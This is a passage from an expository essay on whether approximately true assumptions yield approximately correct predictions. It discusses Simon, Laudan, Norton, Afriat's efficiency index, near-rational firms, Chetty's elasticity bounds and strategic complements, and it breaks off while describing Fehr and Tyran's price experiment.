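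High probability is the wrong sense of "approximately true" for most idealizations. We know it is false that managers never miscalculate or that the air has no pressure, so these assumptions have an uncertainty of 1, and Adams's bound places no limit on the uncertainty of the conclusion. The bound becomes useful once an economist replaces the exact assumption with a range, which combines closeness in value with probability. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% probable that a baker misjudges costs by no more than 10 cents a loaf, and 98% probable that each additional hundred loaves raises the marginal cost by at least $1. If both are true, the bakery's output is within 10 loaves of the most profitable level. By Adams's bound, this conclusion is at least 93% probable.

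### Laudan's objection

Like Simon, scientific realists often move from "true theories predict correctly" to "approximately true theories predict approximately correctly". They hold that our best theories are at least roughly right about the world, including the parts nobody can observe, and they use this step to explain why science succeeds. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that nobody had justified the step. He accepted as self-evident that a true theory will be successful. But he argued that realists treat the claim about approximate truth as equally certain without saying so, when it is a different claim and needs its own argument.

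Few realists had defined approximate truth, so Laudan tried the best-known account, which goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In Laudan's version, a theory is approximately true if it implies many more true statements than false ones. This is truth in most cases, where the cases are the theory's consequences. A theory could meet this definition even if every consequence tested so far were false.

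Laudan also considered a definition that would guarantee predictive success, on which a theory is approximately true if all its observable consequences are within a set distance of the true values. Realists cannot accept this definition, because they also want the theory's claims about unobservable things to be approximately true. Simon could not accept it either, because it brings back the empty reading of his principle, on which assumptions are close enough whenever the prediction succeeds. Laudan added that even a good definition would not be enough for anyone to know when a theory meets it. He concluded that realists were "long on intuitions" about approximate truth and had little else to offer.

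He complained that nobody had shown a connection between approximate truth and success, though he did not deny that there might be one. People can show the connection for particular derivations, and the bakery's bound of 100 loaves per dollar is a small example.

In one of several realist replies, *Approximate truth* (Weston 1987) accepts that realists need a precise notion of approximate truth, since we hardly ever have evidence that a theory fits its subject perfectly. Weston set out to find which inferences are continuous and warned that many common ones are not, so realists cannot freely apply deductive logic to theories that are only approximately true. This concedes much of Laudan's point, but it lets realists check each inference separately instead of doubting them all.

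Stathis Psillos, in his 1999 book *Scientific Realism*, argued that the intuitive notion of approximate truth is clear enough to use without a formal definition. He also held that realists need to defend only the parts of a theory that were responsible for its successes. This helps realists answer one of Laudan's main historical examples. The physicist Augustin Fresnel thought of light as waves in an invisible medium, the aether. His theory correctly predicted a bright spot in the centre of a disc's shadow, but there is no aether. Fresnel's equations for reflected light nevertheless passed unchanged into Maxwell's later theory, so a realist can say that the equations were responsible for the theory's success. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg had instead argued, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), that a theory might be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing.

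The philosopher John Norton thinks that calling a claim "approximately true" leaves too much unclear about how it might be wrong. In *Small-r realism*, Norton (2026) observes that "the Washington Monument is approximately 560 feet tall" is easy to make precise, because the monument is about 554 feet 7 inches tall and we can take "approximately" to mean within 10 feet. "It is approximately true that the Washington Monument, a granite column in the Mall, is 560 feet tall" is harder to make precise, because the error could be in the height, but the monument might instead be outside the Mall or only partly granite. Similarly, a cautious nineteenth-century physicist could have called Newton's theory approximately true without knowing that it fails at speeds near that of light.

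Norton similarly objects to attempts to identify the parts of a theory responsible for its successes, because he thinks scientists can do this reliably only in hindsight. Hindsight is enough to explain past successes, but Simon wanted to know in advance which predictions to trust. To know that, an economist has to say which quantity in the assumption is wrong and by how much.

### Closeness depends on the choice of quantities

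In a 1975 paper, *The accuracy of predictions*, the philosopher David Miller argued that the quantities we use to compare two false theories can affect which one is closer to the truth.

Suppose flour and sugar both cost $1 a kilo. Theory A says that both cost $1.10. Theory B says that flour costs $1.20 and sugar 80 cents. A is closer on both prices, but B is closer on the total for some baskets. A kilo of each costs $2, and A implies $2.20 while B implies exactly $2. A kilo of flour and two of sugar cost $3, and A implies $3.30 while B implies $2.80.

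| | True value | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour, 1 kilo | $1.00 | $1.10 | $1.20 |
| Sugar, 1 kilo | $1.00 | $1.10 | $0.80 |
| Small basket | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Large basket | $3.00 | $3.30 | $2.80 |

B is closer on both baskets because its two errors partly cancel. We can treat either the kilo prices or the basket prices as basic, because we can calculate each pair from the other. The price of sugar is the price of the large basket minus that of the small one, and the price of flour is twice the price of the small basket minus that of the large one.

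A realist who claims that science as a whole is getting closer to the truth has to explain why some quantities matter more than others, perhaps because those are the ones in the laws of nature. Simon's question is easier because the prediction determines which errors matter. Someone who sells the baskets should prefer theory B, and someone who sells only flour should prefer A. So "close to the assumptions" has no meaning until one has said what the model is for. The same choice arises in later sections, where one has to decide how to measure whether an agent is nearly rational.

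### A particle on a bull's forehead

The same two objects can also be close by one measure and far apart by another when the measures differ in how much of the future they cover. An example that Duhem took from an 1898 paper by Hadamard shows this, and in it no better instrument can make the deduction useful. A particle slides without friction on a surface that curves like a saddle at every point, which Duhem described as the forehead of a bull whose horns and ears stretch out to infinity. Guillaume (2011) quotes the passage at length in *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa*.

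Some particles circle the right horn forever. Others circle it for a while and then slide away to infinity along one of the horns or ears. The exact starting point and direction determine which happens, but a measurement gives only a small spot and a narrow bundle of directions. If these include a start from which the particle circles forever, they also include starts from which it escapes by each of the four ways out. A better measurement still includes such starts, and only ensures that the escaping particles circle the horn more times before they leave.

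Hadamard later introduced the idea of a well-posed problem. In the modern definition, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. Hadamard's first version, from 1902, required only existence and uniqueness. Fletcher notes a puzzle here, because the sliding particle meets all three conditions. Its path depends continuously on its starting state, yet small errors in that state make Duhem's deduction useless.

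Fletcher's solution is that the two men were implicitly measuring closeness between paths in different ways. By one measure, two paths are close if the particles' positions and velocities stay within ε of each other up to some finite time T, while by the other they must stay within ε forever. Suppose two particles start side by side and one moves a millimetre per second faster. After a minute they are 6 cm apart, and after a year about 32 km. Matching their speeds to within a tenth of a millimetre per second keeps them within a centimetre of each other for 100 seconds, and a closer match can do the same for any longer finite period. But unless the speeds are exactly equal, the particles will eventually be more than a centimetre apart.

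Hadamard's particle is continuous in the finite sense, but that doesn't let us predict whether it ever escapes, because escape depends on its entire future. Duhem suspected that the solar system might be similar. Astronomers can predict where the planets will be next year despite small errors in the planets' present positions, but those errors might make it impossible to infer whether the planets will stay in orbit forever. Fletcher thinks both men would have agreed that the finite measure is the right one for astronomy, since nobody can observe the planets for all time.

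A claim that a model is approximately correct therefore needs a time limit. Economists often predict where a market will end up "in the long run" without giving one, as Friedman does when he argues that firms far from maximum returns tend to disappear. Such a prediction is safe if errors die out over time. If they do not, the model may still be accurate for the next few years, and the economist has to work out how many.

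### Errors in the equations

Duhem's physicist knows the laws of motion and is unsure only of the starting values. Simon, by contrast, thought that managers do not choose by the rule in the economist's model, so the model is wrong again at every decision, however well the economist measures the starting values.

A pendulum shows how such an error can matter. In a frictionless model, a pendulum swings forever, but any friction at all eventually brings it to rest. The long-run behaviour therefore differs in kind, though the difference is slight over a short time. If friction shrinks each swing by 0.1%, the model is about 1% off after 10 swings, but after 1,000 swings the pendulum swings only 37% as far as it did at first.

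A model of a pendulum *with* friction is less fragile. If the real friction is a little higher or lower than the model assumes, the pendulum still comes to rest in the same place. Mathematicians call such a system structurally stable, a concept that goes back to a 1937 paper by Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontrjagin, who used the word "rough". According to Fletcher, a system is structurally stable if all systems with sufficiently similar rules behave in qualitatively the same way. For example, they have the same kinds of resting points and approach or leave them in the same way. Individual paths can still shift, so structural stability protects the prediction that the pendulum will stop, but not a prediction of when it will stop.

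Philosophers have argued about how often small errors in a model's rules ruin its forecasts. They call this the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting values grow large. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith, 2014) sets out the worry using a model of the fish in a pond that differs from the true rule by a small term. A simpler change has a similar effect. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and suppose that next year's share is 4x(1 − x). Replace the 4 with 3.99, an error of 0.25%, and start both versions with the pond 30% full.

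| Year | With 4 | With 3.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 14.4% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| 7 | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 1.1% |

The two versions nearly agree for three years. By the eighth, one pond is almost half full and the other is almost empty.

Forecasters usually handle errors in the starting values by running the model from many possible starts and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues argued that this does not fix errors in the model's rule. If the rule is slightly wrong, the probabilities can be badly wrong, and a forecaster may give almost no chance to what actually happens. They thought this cast doubt on detailed probability forecasts from climate models, whose equations are known to be imperfect.

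The philosopher Eric Winsberg has disputed this with several co-authors, including William Goodwin in a 2016 paper. They argue that the butterfly effect has no real counterpart for errors in the rules. In a chaotic system, almost every small error in the starting state grows quickly. A lack of structural stability means only that *some* nearby rule behaves differently in kind, not that most do or that the difference shows up soon. On their view, we can learn little about climate models from one fish pond with a deliberately chosen error. They add that the danger depends on the question, since a model can be useless for one forecast and reliable for another. The pond illustrates this, because over the eight years it is 52% full on average with the original rule and 51% full with the altered one.

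Frigg and Smith replied in 2022 that the criticisms fail, and that errors in an unstable model's structure do limit the probability forecasts it can support. Both sides can accept that a tiny error in a rule sometimes ruins a forecast. They disagree about how common this is and about who has to show that a given model is safe from it. For Simon's purposes, the modeller should have to show this, because Simon wanted to rely on economic predictions that nobody could test directly. But the modeller would only need to show that the model is safe for the prediction in question, such as average output over several years.

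### When the ideal case is not the limit of the near cases

Simon's principle compares real cases with an ideal one, and so far the ideal case has been a perfectly good object with known properties. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, warns that it may not be. He calls an inexact description of a real system an approximation. An idealization, in his terms, is a *different* system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the real one inexactly. For a body that falls from rest through thin air, where resistance is proportional to speed, the speed after t seconds is

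v = gt − ½gkt² + …

where k measures the resistance. Dropping everything after gt gives an approximation, and the next term shows roughly how large the error is. To turn this into an idealization, one imagines a second body that falls in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly right.

Both methods give the same answer here, but they can give different answers in other cases. Take a sphere with a radius of 1 and stretch it in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid that tapers towards both ends. In the limit it becomes an infinitely long cylinder with a radius of 1. The cylinder's ratio of surface area to volume is 2, because each unit of length has a surface area of 2π and a volume of π. One would expect the ratio for a very long ellipsoid to be close to 2.

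In fact it is close to 2.36. If a is the distance from the centre to either tip, the volume is 4πa/3 and the surface gets ever closer to π²a. The ratio therefore tends to

π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36

Stretching the ellipsoid never closes the gap, because the ellipsoid always tapers. Halfway from the centre to the tip, its radius is 0.87 times its radius at the centre, however long it is, and thinner sections have more surface for their volume. Any section of fixed length around the middle approaches the shape of the cylinder as the ellipsoid gets longer, but the ratio of surface to volume depends on the whole length, just as the fate of Hadamard's particle depends on its whole future.

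The result depends on how we approach the ideal case. If we instead cut the sphere in half and insert a longer and longer cylinder between the halves, the resulting capsule's ratio of surface area to volume tends to 2, because the rounded ends stay the same size and matter less and less. Someone who knows only that an object is "almost an infinite cylinder" therefore cannot tell whether 2 is a good estimate. An infinite cylinder is an idealization of the long capsule but not of the long ellipsoid, for which 3π/4 is still a good approximation.

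Sometimes the ideal case does not exist. As a sphere grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, tends to zero, but there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre. In other cases the ideal case exists but behaves differently from the finite ones. Norton shows that an infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving with no cause, violating the conservation of energy, although no finite row can.

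Perfect competition raises the same difficulty. In a market with n equal firms, each has a share of 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows, so "each firm's share is negligible" is a good approximation for a large market. But an infinite list of equal firms cannot be the ideal market, because the shares must add up to 1, and they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. Economists who want an exact ideal type instead imagine a continuum of firms, like the points on a line, in which each firm has zero share but an interval of firms can have a positive share. They still have to show, for each prediction, that large finite markets approach this one as the capsule approaches the cylinder.

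## Nearly rational agents: small losses, large differences in behaviour

Few economists believe that people maximize exactly. The usual defence of assuming that they do is that they come close, but an agent can be close to a maximizer in how much it loses, in what it does, or in how consistent its choices are.

The baker who thinks that every loaf costs 10 cents less than it does makes 310 loaves instead of 300, an error of about 3%. The ten extra loaves sell for $4 and cost between $4 and $4.10 each, so the baker loses only about 50 cents. The baker's choices are still perfectly consistent, because this baker responds to every change in the price of bread exactly as a perfect maximizer with slightly lower costs would. A baker who underestimated costs by $2 a loaf would be just as consistent, but would make 500 loaves and lose $200.

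### Afriat's index of consistency

Economists often cannot observe what a person wants, so they cannot calculate the best action or the loss from not taking it. They can still check whether the person's choices fit *any* utility function. For example, they can check this for the fruit a shopper buys with $10 each week.

| | Apples, each | Pears, each | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
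|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket and had $2 left for more fruit, so the shopper seems to prefer the first basket. In week 2 the shopper seems to prefer the second, by the same reasoning. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that involve longer chains of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits all of them.

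In 1973 Afriat proposed an index of how inconsistent a set of purchases is, now usually called the critical cost efficiency index. A basket counts as rejected only if it would have cost no more than a share e of what the shopper spent. For a shopper who spent $10, e = 0.9 means that any basket costing up to $9 counts as rejected, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the other basket costs exactly the $8 limit. The shopper could then like both baskets equally, so the contradiction disappears. The index is the highest e that removes all contradictions, which is 0.8 here. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

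In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the index as a measure of overspending. If the shopper likes the second basket at least as much as the first, buying it in week 1 would have given at least as much satisfaction for $8. If the shopper prefers the first basket, the same is true of buying it in week 2. So whatever the shopper's tastes, at least one purchase cost 20% too much. The index also implies that some utility function fits the data with no purchase wasting noticeably more than that.

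*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique 2021) disputes the common reading of the index as a measure of wasted income. In an example from Polisson and Quah, a shopper buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. This costs $10, and buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $8. Yet the shopper scores a perfect 1, which on the common reading means no waste. Polisson and Quah defend the score by saying the shopper may have wanted a feast when prices were high. That is reasonable, but it means the index measures waste only relative to what the shopper is assumed to have wanted on each occasion.

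Echenique also shows that a person with less stable preferences than another can score as more rational. This can happen partly because the index depends on the choices a person faces. If a shopper's budget doubles from $10 one week to $20 the next while prices stay the same, and the shopper spends all of it both weeks, the two purchases can't contradict each other, because the shopper couldn't have afforded the second basket in the first week. The score would be 1 even if the shopper's tastes reversed completely between the weeks.

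Afriat's index remains the most common measure of how close choices are to rational, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026). It is easy to calculate, unlike several of its rivals. One rival that is harder to calculate is the Houtman-Maks index, which is the size of the largest group of choices that are fully consistent with one another. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) develops new ways to compute it. In the fruit shopper's case, one of the two purchases has to be dropped to make the rest consistent. That would still be true if the other basket had cost $9.99 instead of $8, even though Afriat's index would then be 0.999. The Houtman-Maks index thus measures whether rationality holds in most cases, while Afriat's measures whether it is close in value.

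Neither measures how far the choices themselves are from optimal ones. Quah and Tang's (2025) method can be used for this, since it calculates how much the observed choices or the prices would have to change to make the data consistent. This calculation is harder for expected utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses Afriat's index to score people's choices under uncertainty against a series of increasingly strict theories, so each fall in the score shows how much the fit worsens when a requirement is added. It uses that index partly because nobody knows how to compute a recent distance-based alternative exactly for expected utility.

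An economist cannot tell from a high score which utility function to use for predictions. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that minimizing the standard measures of misfit usually fails to produce a best-fitting utility function, although the data can still support some comparisons of what makes a person better off. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This happens if the other basket would have cost exactly $10 in week 1 and only $5 in week 2, because any reduction in e removes the first comparison and with it the contradiction.

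### The square-root rule

When the agent's goal is known, the loss and the distance from the best action are both measurable, and a simple formula connects them. Suppose a firm that charges a price p earns a profit of

100 − (p − 10)²

The best price is $10, which earns $100. Charging $11 earns $99, so a price error of 10% costs 1% of profit.

| Price charged | Error in price | Profit lost | Error in price ÷ profit lost |
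|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| $10.10 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| $10.01 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The same pattern appears near almost any smooth maximum. At the top of a smooth hill the ground is level, so the first small step costs hardly any height. If d is the distance from the best action and k measures how sharply the hill curves at the top, the loss is approximately

½kd²

An agent that tolerates a loss of up to ε can therefore be as far from the best action as

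d = √(2ε/k)

For the firm above, k is 2 and the distance is √ε. An ε of $1 allows an error of $1 in the price, and an ε of one cent allows an error of 10 cents.

Simon's principle holds here in the sense of continuity, since a loss of no more than d² keeps the price within d of $10. But as the firm gets closer to full rationality, the ratio of its pricing error to its loss grows without limit, as with the square root function near zero.

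The errors shrink when a researcher infers profits from prices. A researcher who finds that firms set prices within 1% of the best price can conclude that they earn within 0.01% of the maximum profit. So Simon's proposal to observe managers directly works well if researchers observe prices and predict profits.

Most general arguments for maximization limit losses rather than behaviour. In Friedman's appeal to survival, for example, if competition eliminated every firm whose profit was more than 1% below its maximum, the survivors could still charge anything from $9 to $11. Learning from experience has the same problem. A firm that charges $10.10 instead of $10 loses one cent in every $100 of profit, which it would hardly notice among ordinary fluctuations.

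The rule does not apply where the maximum is a sharp peak. If profit were 100 − 10 × |p − 10|, a loss of 1% would allow a price error of only 1%, and the ratio of price error to loss would stay at 1 however small the loss became. A flatter maximum allows a larger price error for a small loss. If profit were 100 − (p − 10)⁴, a loss of 0.01% would allow a price error of about 3%.

### Akerlof and Yellen's near-rational firms

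In two papers published in 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued that behaviour that causes agents only small losses can have large effects.

Akerlof and Yellen's *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* concerns what happens when a central bank increases the money supply. If every firm in the model maximizes profit, all prices and wages rise in proportion to the money supply, and output stays the same. Akerlof and Yellen assumed instead that some firms follow a rule of thumb and leave their prices and wages unchanged, while the rest maximize profit. The increase in money then raises output and employment in the short run.

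Jones and Stock (1987), in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, give Akerlof and Yellen's definition of near-rational behaviour. The agent's loss from such behaviour must be "second order" in the size of the shock, or roughly proportional to the square of the shock. A first-order effect is proportional to the shock itself, so when the shock is small, it is much larger than a second-order effect.

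The profit formula above illustrates the difference. Suppose the money supply and total spending rise by the same percentage, the best price rises with them, and half of all firms keep charging $10.

| Rise in spending | Best price | Profit lost by charging $10 | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.10 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 5% | $10.50 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 10% | $11.00 | 1% | 4.8% |

When spending rises by 10%, the average price rises by 5%, so buyers can afford about 4.8% more goods. This effect on output is almost five times the loss of profit. When spending rises by 1%, the effect is about fifty times the loss. These figures ignore how the firms that adjust respond to those that do not.

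Economists call the reasoning behind the small losses the envelope argument. A change in the money supply affects a firm's profit whether or not the firm reacts. Reacting adds little, because the firm starts from the best price, where a small change in price makes almost no difference to profit. A firm that adjusts perfectly and one that does nothing therefore earn the same to first order. The argument does not apply to the economy's output, because firms do not set prices to maximize it. Output does not start at a maximum, so a small change in prices can change it by a proportionate amount.

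Two features of the model ensure that the firms are at a smooth maximum. First, the firms are monopolistic competitors. Each sells a somewhat different product, so it loses only some customers when its price is slightly too high, whereas a perfect competitor would lose all of them. Second, the firms pay an efficiency wage, which is higher than they need to pay to find workers, because better pay makes workers more productive. A wage slightly above or below the best one then costs little, and since more people want jobs at that wage than can find them, firms can hire more when demand rises.

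In their other paper, *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?*, Akerlof and Yellen argue that they can. Jones and Stock say it gives a wide range of examples in which actions that cost the individual almost nothing have large social costs or benefits. They mention a related result by the economist Gregory Mankiw, also from 1985. A monopolist may leave its price unchanged to avoid a small "menu cost", such as the cost of printing new price lists, and the loss to society can be much larger than that cost. The monopolist charges more than it costs to make one more unit, so society loses something of value with each sale that does not happen.

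The result does not depend on monopolistic competition or efficiency wages, as Akerlof and Yellen had suspected. Jones and Stock prove this with a model of competitive markets in which the near-rational firms make a mistake about quantities instead of prices. When demand rises, these firms hire enough workers to meet it, at the going wage. This pushes wages up, so the maximizing firms cut jobs, which offsets only part of the increase in employment. Total employment and output rise in proportion to the shock, while the near-rational firms' losses are proportional to its square.

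These models show that nearly costless mistakes can have large effects, but they do not measure how many firms make such mistakes. They also become less plausible for large shocks. In the simple example, a firm that failed to react to a 50% rise in spending would lose 25% of its profit, so it would have a strong reason to change its price.

### Spending the pay cheque

According to the permanent-income theory of consumption, people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. They spend more as soon as they learn of a future raise, and they save most of a temporary windfall. National data often contradicted this theory. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated how much consumers would lose by departing from it.

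Cochrane considered a consumer who ignores the theory and spends exactly their income each quarter. Under the assumptions of the popular tests, this consumer typically loses less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter compared with the best plan. In a working version of the paper, Cochrane suggested that small transaction and information costs could therefore explain why the tests rejected the theory.

A rough calculation shows why the amounts are so small. If utility is the logarithm of spending, spending a fraction x more or less than the best amount costs about x²/2 of that amount. For someone who spends $3,000 a quarter, a 1% error costs 15 cents. National income changes little from one quarter to the next, so the errors in such tests are small. For a worker whose income drops by 30%, a 30% error would cost about $135 by the same formula, 900 times as much. Cochrane's result therefore does not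 imply that people can ignore the theory when they lose their jobs.

Cochrane concluded that the theory makes no predictions about national data that are robust to small costs. This undermines tests of the theory as well as the theory itself. If a prediction fails only by an amount that would cost consumers a few cents, the failure is weak evidence that they are not trying to do what the theory describes. Likewise, a successful prediction would be weak evidence that they maximize precisely. Cochrane later described the range of behaviour with trivial costs as a kind of "economic standard errors" for a model's predictions. They show how far behaviour might be from the prediction because people do not bother with trivial gains, much as statistical standard errors show how far an estimate might be off because the sample is small. They are one answer to Simon's complaint that statisticians had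 not formalized tolerance.

### Predicting a range instead of a point

In *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, Chetty (2012) turned this idea into an estimation method. He starts with a loss that people might plausibly tolerate, calculates the full range of behaviour that keeps the loss within that limit, and predicts that actual behaviour will fall in that range.

The firm with a best price of $10 may charge anything from $9 to $11 if it tolerates a loss of 1%. If a rise in costs moves the best price to $13, the new range is $12 to $14. The ranges do not overlap, so an economist can predict that the price will rise by at least $1. If the best price moves only to $11, the new range is $10 to $12, and the firm could even lower its price, from $11 to $10. The effects of small changes in incentives are thus the hardest to predict, even though the model's assumptions seem to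 change least in these cases.

Chetty applied the method to labour supply. The central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which people change their hours of work when their after-tax pay changes by 1%, excluding the effect of being richer or poorer. Studies of individual tax changes mostly found elasticities close to zero, while comparisons between countries with different taxes found larger ones. Chetty asked whether "frictions", such as inattention or the trouble of changing jobs, could explain the difference if they cost people only about 1% of after-tax earnings.

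For a choice of quantity, Chetty shows that a person with a true elasticity E who tolerates a loss of δ can be away from the best choice by a proportion of about

√(2Eδ)

With E = 1 and δ = 1%, this is 14% in either direction. The elasticity appears in the formula because people who respond strongly to prices lose little by consuming or working slightly more or less than is best for them.

When a study compares behaviour before and after a change in pay, an error of this size can occur at both ends. If Ê is the elasticity that the study observes and Δ is the size of the change in pay, then approximately

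|Ê − E| ≤ 2√(2Eδ) / Δ

Suppose pay rises by 20% and nobody changes their hours, so Ê = 0. With δ = 1%, the true elasticity could still be anything up to 2. If nobody reacts to a 40% rise, the elasticity can be no higher than 0.5. Doubling the size of the change cuts the upper limit to a quarter of its size, and Chetty concludes that more can be learned from a few large tax changes than from many small ones.

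The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 let people with incomes below $100,000 keep 15–20% more of each extra dollar they earned. Assuming a true elasticity of 0.5, Chetty calculated that someone earning $100,000 should have earned $13,000 more in response. Not doing so would have cost this person only $1,000 a year, after allowing for the extra effort, and finding the extra work could easily have cost more than that in the short run. Someone earning $200,000 would have lost $4,500 a year by not responding, nearly 3% of after-tax earnings, and studies found short-run responses only among top earners. But Chetty thinks those responses probably reflect changes in how top earners reported their income, not in how much they worked, so they fit the theory less well than they seem to.

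Chetty therefore excluded studies of top earners from the preferred estimate, along with comparisons between countries, because other differences between the countries could distort those comparisons. The remaining 15 estimates averaged 0.15. If people tolerate losses of 0.5% of after-tax earnings, all 15 are compatible with a single true elasticity, which is 0.33. If they tolerate 1%, it could be from 0.28 to 0.54, and if they tolerate 5%, from 0.15 to 1.23. The average from the cross-country and other long-run comparisons was 0.32, so small frictions can account for the gap between the two kinds of study.

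Frictions matter much less for the decision whether to work at all. Most people are clearly better off either with a job or without one, and would lose a lot by choosing wrongly. Only those who are almost indifferent can choose wrongly with little loss. With an elasticity of 1 and a tolerated loss δ of 1%, the number of people who work can differ from the best number by only about 1%, compared with 14% for a choice of quantity. The error is proportional to δ rather than to its square root, so the amplification is bounded. Chetty's estimate for this elasticity is 0.25.

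*Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* supports the explanation with different evidence, from Danish tax records. It examines how many people earn just below an income at which the tax rate jumps. Larger jumps produce larger measured elasticities, as one would expect if people ignore small incentives and respond to big ones. A model fitted to these patterns gives a lower bound of 0.34 for the long-run elasticity, about ten times what standard methods give for wage earners in the same data.

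Chetty's method supplies much of what Simon's principle of continuity lacked. No fixed number L limits the amplification near a smooth maximum, but the square-root formula gives a definite limit on the error for any stated loss. An economist can calculate this limit before seeing whether the prediction succeeds. However, the method requires strong evidence: to predict the quantity of a good to within 1% when the elasticity is 1, one must know that people lose no more than 0.005% of what they spend on it.

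The range also depends on the tolerated loss, which the economist has to choose, and on which studies are included. Chetty offers a loss of 1% only as a plausible benchmark. The first version of his paper, from 2009, pooled twenty studies, including some of the kinds later left out, and arrived at a much narrower range of 0.47 to 0.54. Above all, Chetty warns that the bounds are valid only if the model is correct apart from the frictions. For the bakery that keeps relatives employed, a range drawn around the profit-maximizing output would be centred on the wrong output.

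## From individuals to markets: when small errors grow and when they shrink

Simon wanted to derive Z, the claim about market prices and quantities, from true claims about businessmen and true rules for adding up what they do. Adding up can itself change the size of an error. If every bakery in a town bakes 1% too many loaves and nobody reacts, the town's output is 1% too high. But bakers react to one another, and their reactions can make the total error larger or smaller.

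### Strategic complements and substitutes

Actions are strategic complements if each agent wants to do more of something when the others do more of it, and strategic substitutes if each agent wants to do less. Prices are often complements, because a café can charge more without losing many customers when nearby cafés have raised their prices. Quantities are often substitutes, because the price of bread falls when other bakeries bake more, and a bakery then does best to bake less.

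In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman (1989) found that when agents' actions are complements, bad forecasters influence an economy more than their numbers would suggest, because good forecasters have a reason to imitate them. When actions are substitutes, good forecasters have a reason to do the opposite and so offset part of the error.

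A simple model shows how large these effects can be. Let A be the average action, and suppose that a rational agent's best choice is a + bA, where b is between −1 and 1. Complements have a positive b and substitutes a negative one. If everyone is rational, the average settles at the value A* for which A* = a + bA*. Now suppose that a share q of the agents are irrational and always choose A* + d. The average becomes

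A = (1 − q)(a + bA) + q(A* + d)

Replacing a with A* − bA* and rearranging gives

A − A* = qd / (1 − (1 − q)b)

Suppose that 10% of cafés charge $1 too much for coffee, and that the other cafés raise their prices by 90 cents for every $1 rise in the average price (b = 0.9). The mistake raises the average by 10 cents. The other cafés respond by charging 9 cents more, which adds 8.1 cents to the average, and they keep responding to each further increase until the average has risen by 53 cents. Now suppose that 10% of bakeries bake 100 loaves too many, and that the other bakeries bake 0.9 fewer loaves for every one-loaf rise in the average (b = −0.9). The average would rise by 10 loaves if nobody reacted, but because the other bakeries cut back, it rises by only 5.5.

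| Share of irrational agents | Shift in average, b = 0.9 | Shift in average, b = 0 | Shift in average, b = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.092d | 0.010d | 0.005d |
| 10% | 0.53d | 0.10d | 0.055d |
| 50% | 0.91d | 0.50d | 0.34d |
| 100% | d | d | d |

With complements, the first few irrational agents distort the outcome the most. When all agents are irrational, b makes no difference, because no rational agents are left to react.

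Simon's principle holds here in the sense of continuity, since the shift goes to zero as q does. When b is positive, the shift is also never more than qd/(1 − b), but that bound is ten times qd when b is 0.9 and a hundred times qd when b is 0.99. An economist who has measured how many cafés misprice their coffee, and by how much, therefore still has to find out how strongly cafés respond to one another. Watching the rational cafés would not reveal a problem, because the price they charge, though 47 cents higher than the model predicts, is the best one for them given what the others charge.

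### Fehr and Tyran's price-setting experiment

In *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested whether small individual mistakes can delay a whole market's adjustment. They put students at the University of Zürich into groups of four. Each round, every student chose a whole-number price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the other three. A student's earnings depended on their own price, the others' average price and a "money supply" set by the experimenters. Prices were complements, meaning that a student's best price rose with the others' average price. The game had a single equilibrium, with an average price of 18. No other outcome could make one student better off without making another worse off, so the students had nothing to gain from colluding.

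After 20 rounds, the experimenters announced a two-thirds cut in the money supply and handed out new payoff tables. The equilibrium average price fell from 18 to 6. If the students all cut their prices by two-thirds, they would earn what they had earned before. Changing a price cost nothing, and everyone knew about the cut before choosing, so rational students who expected the others to be rational would have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

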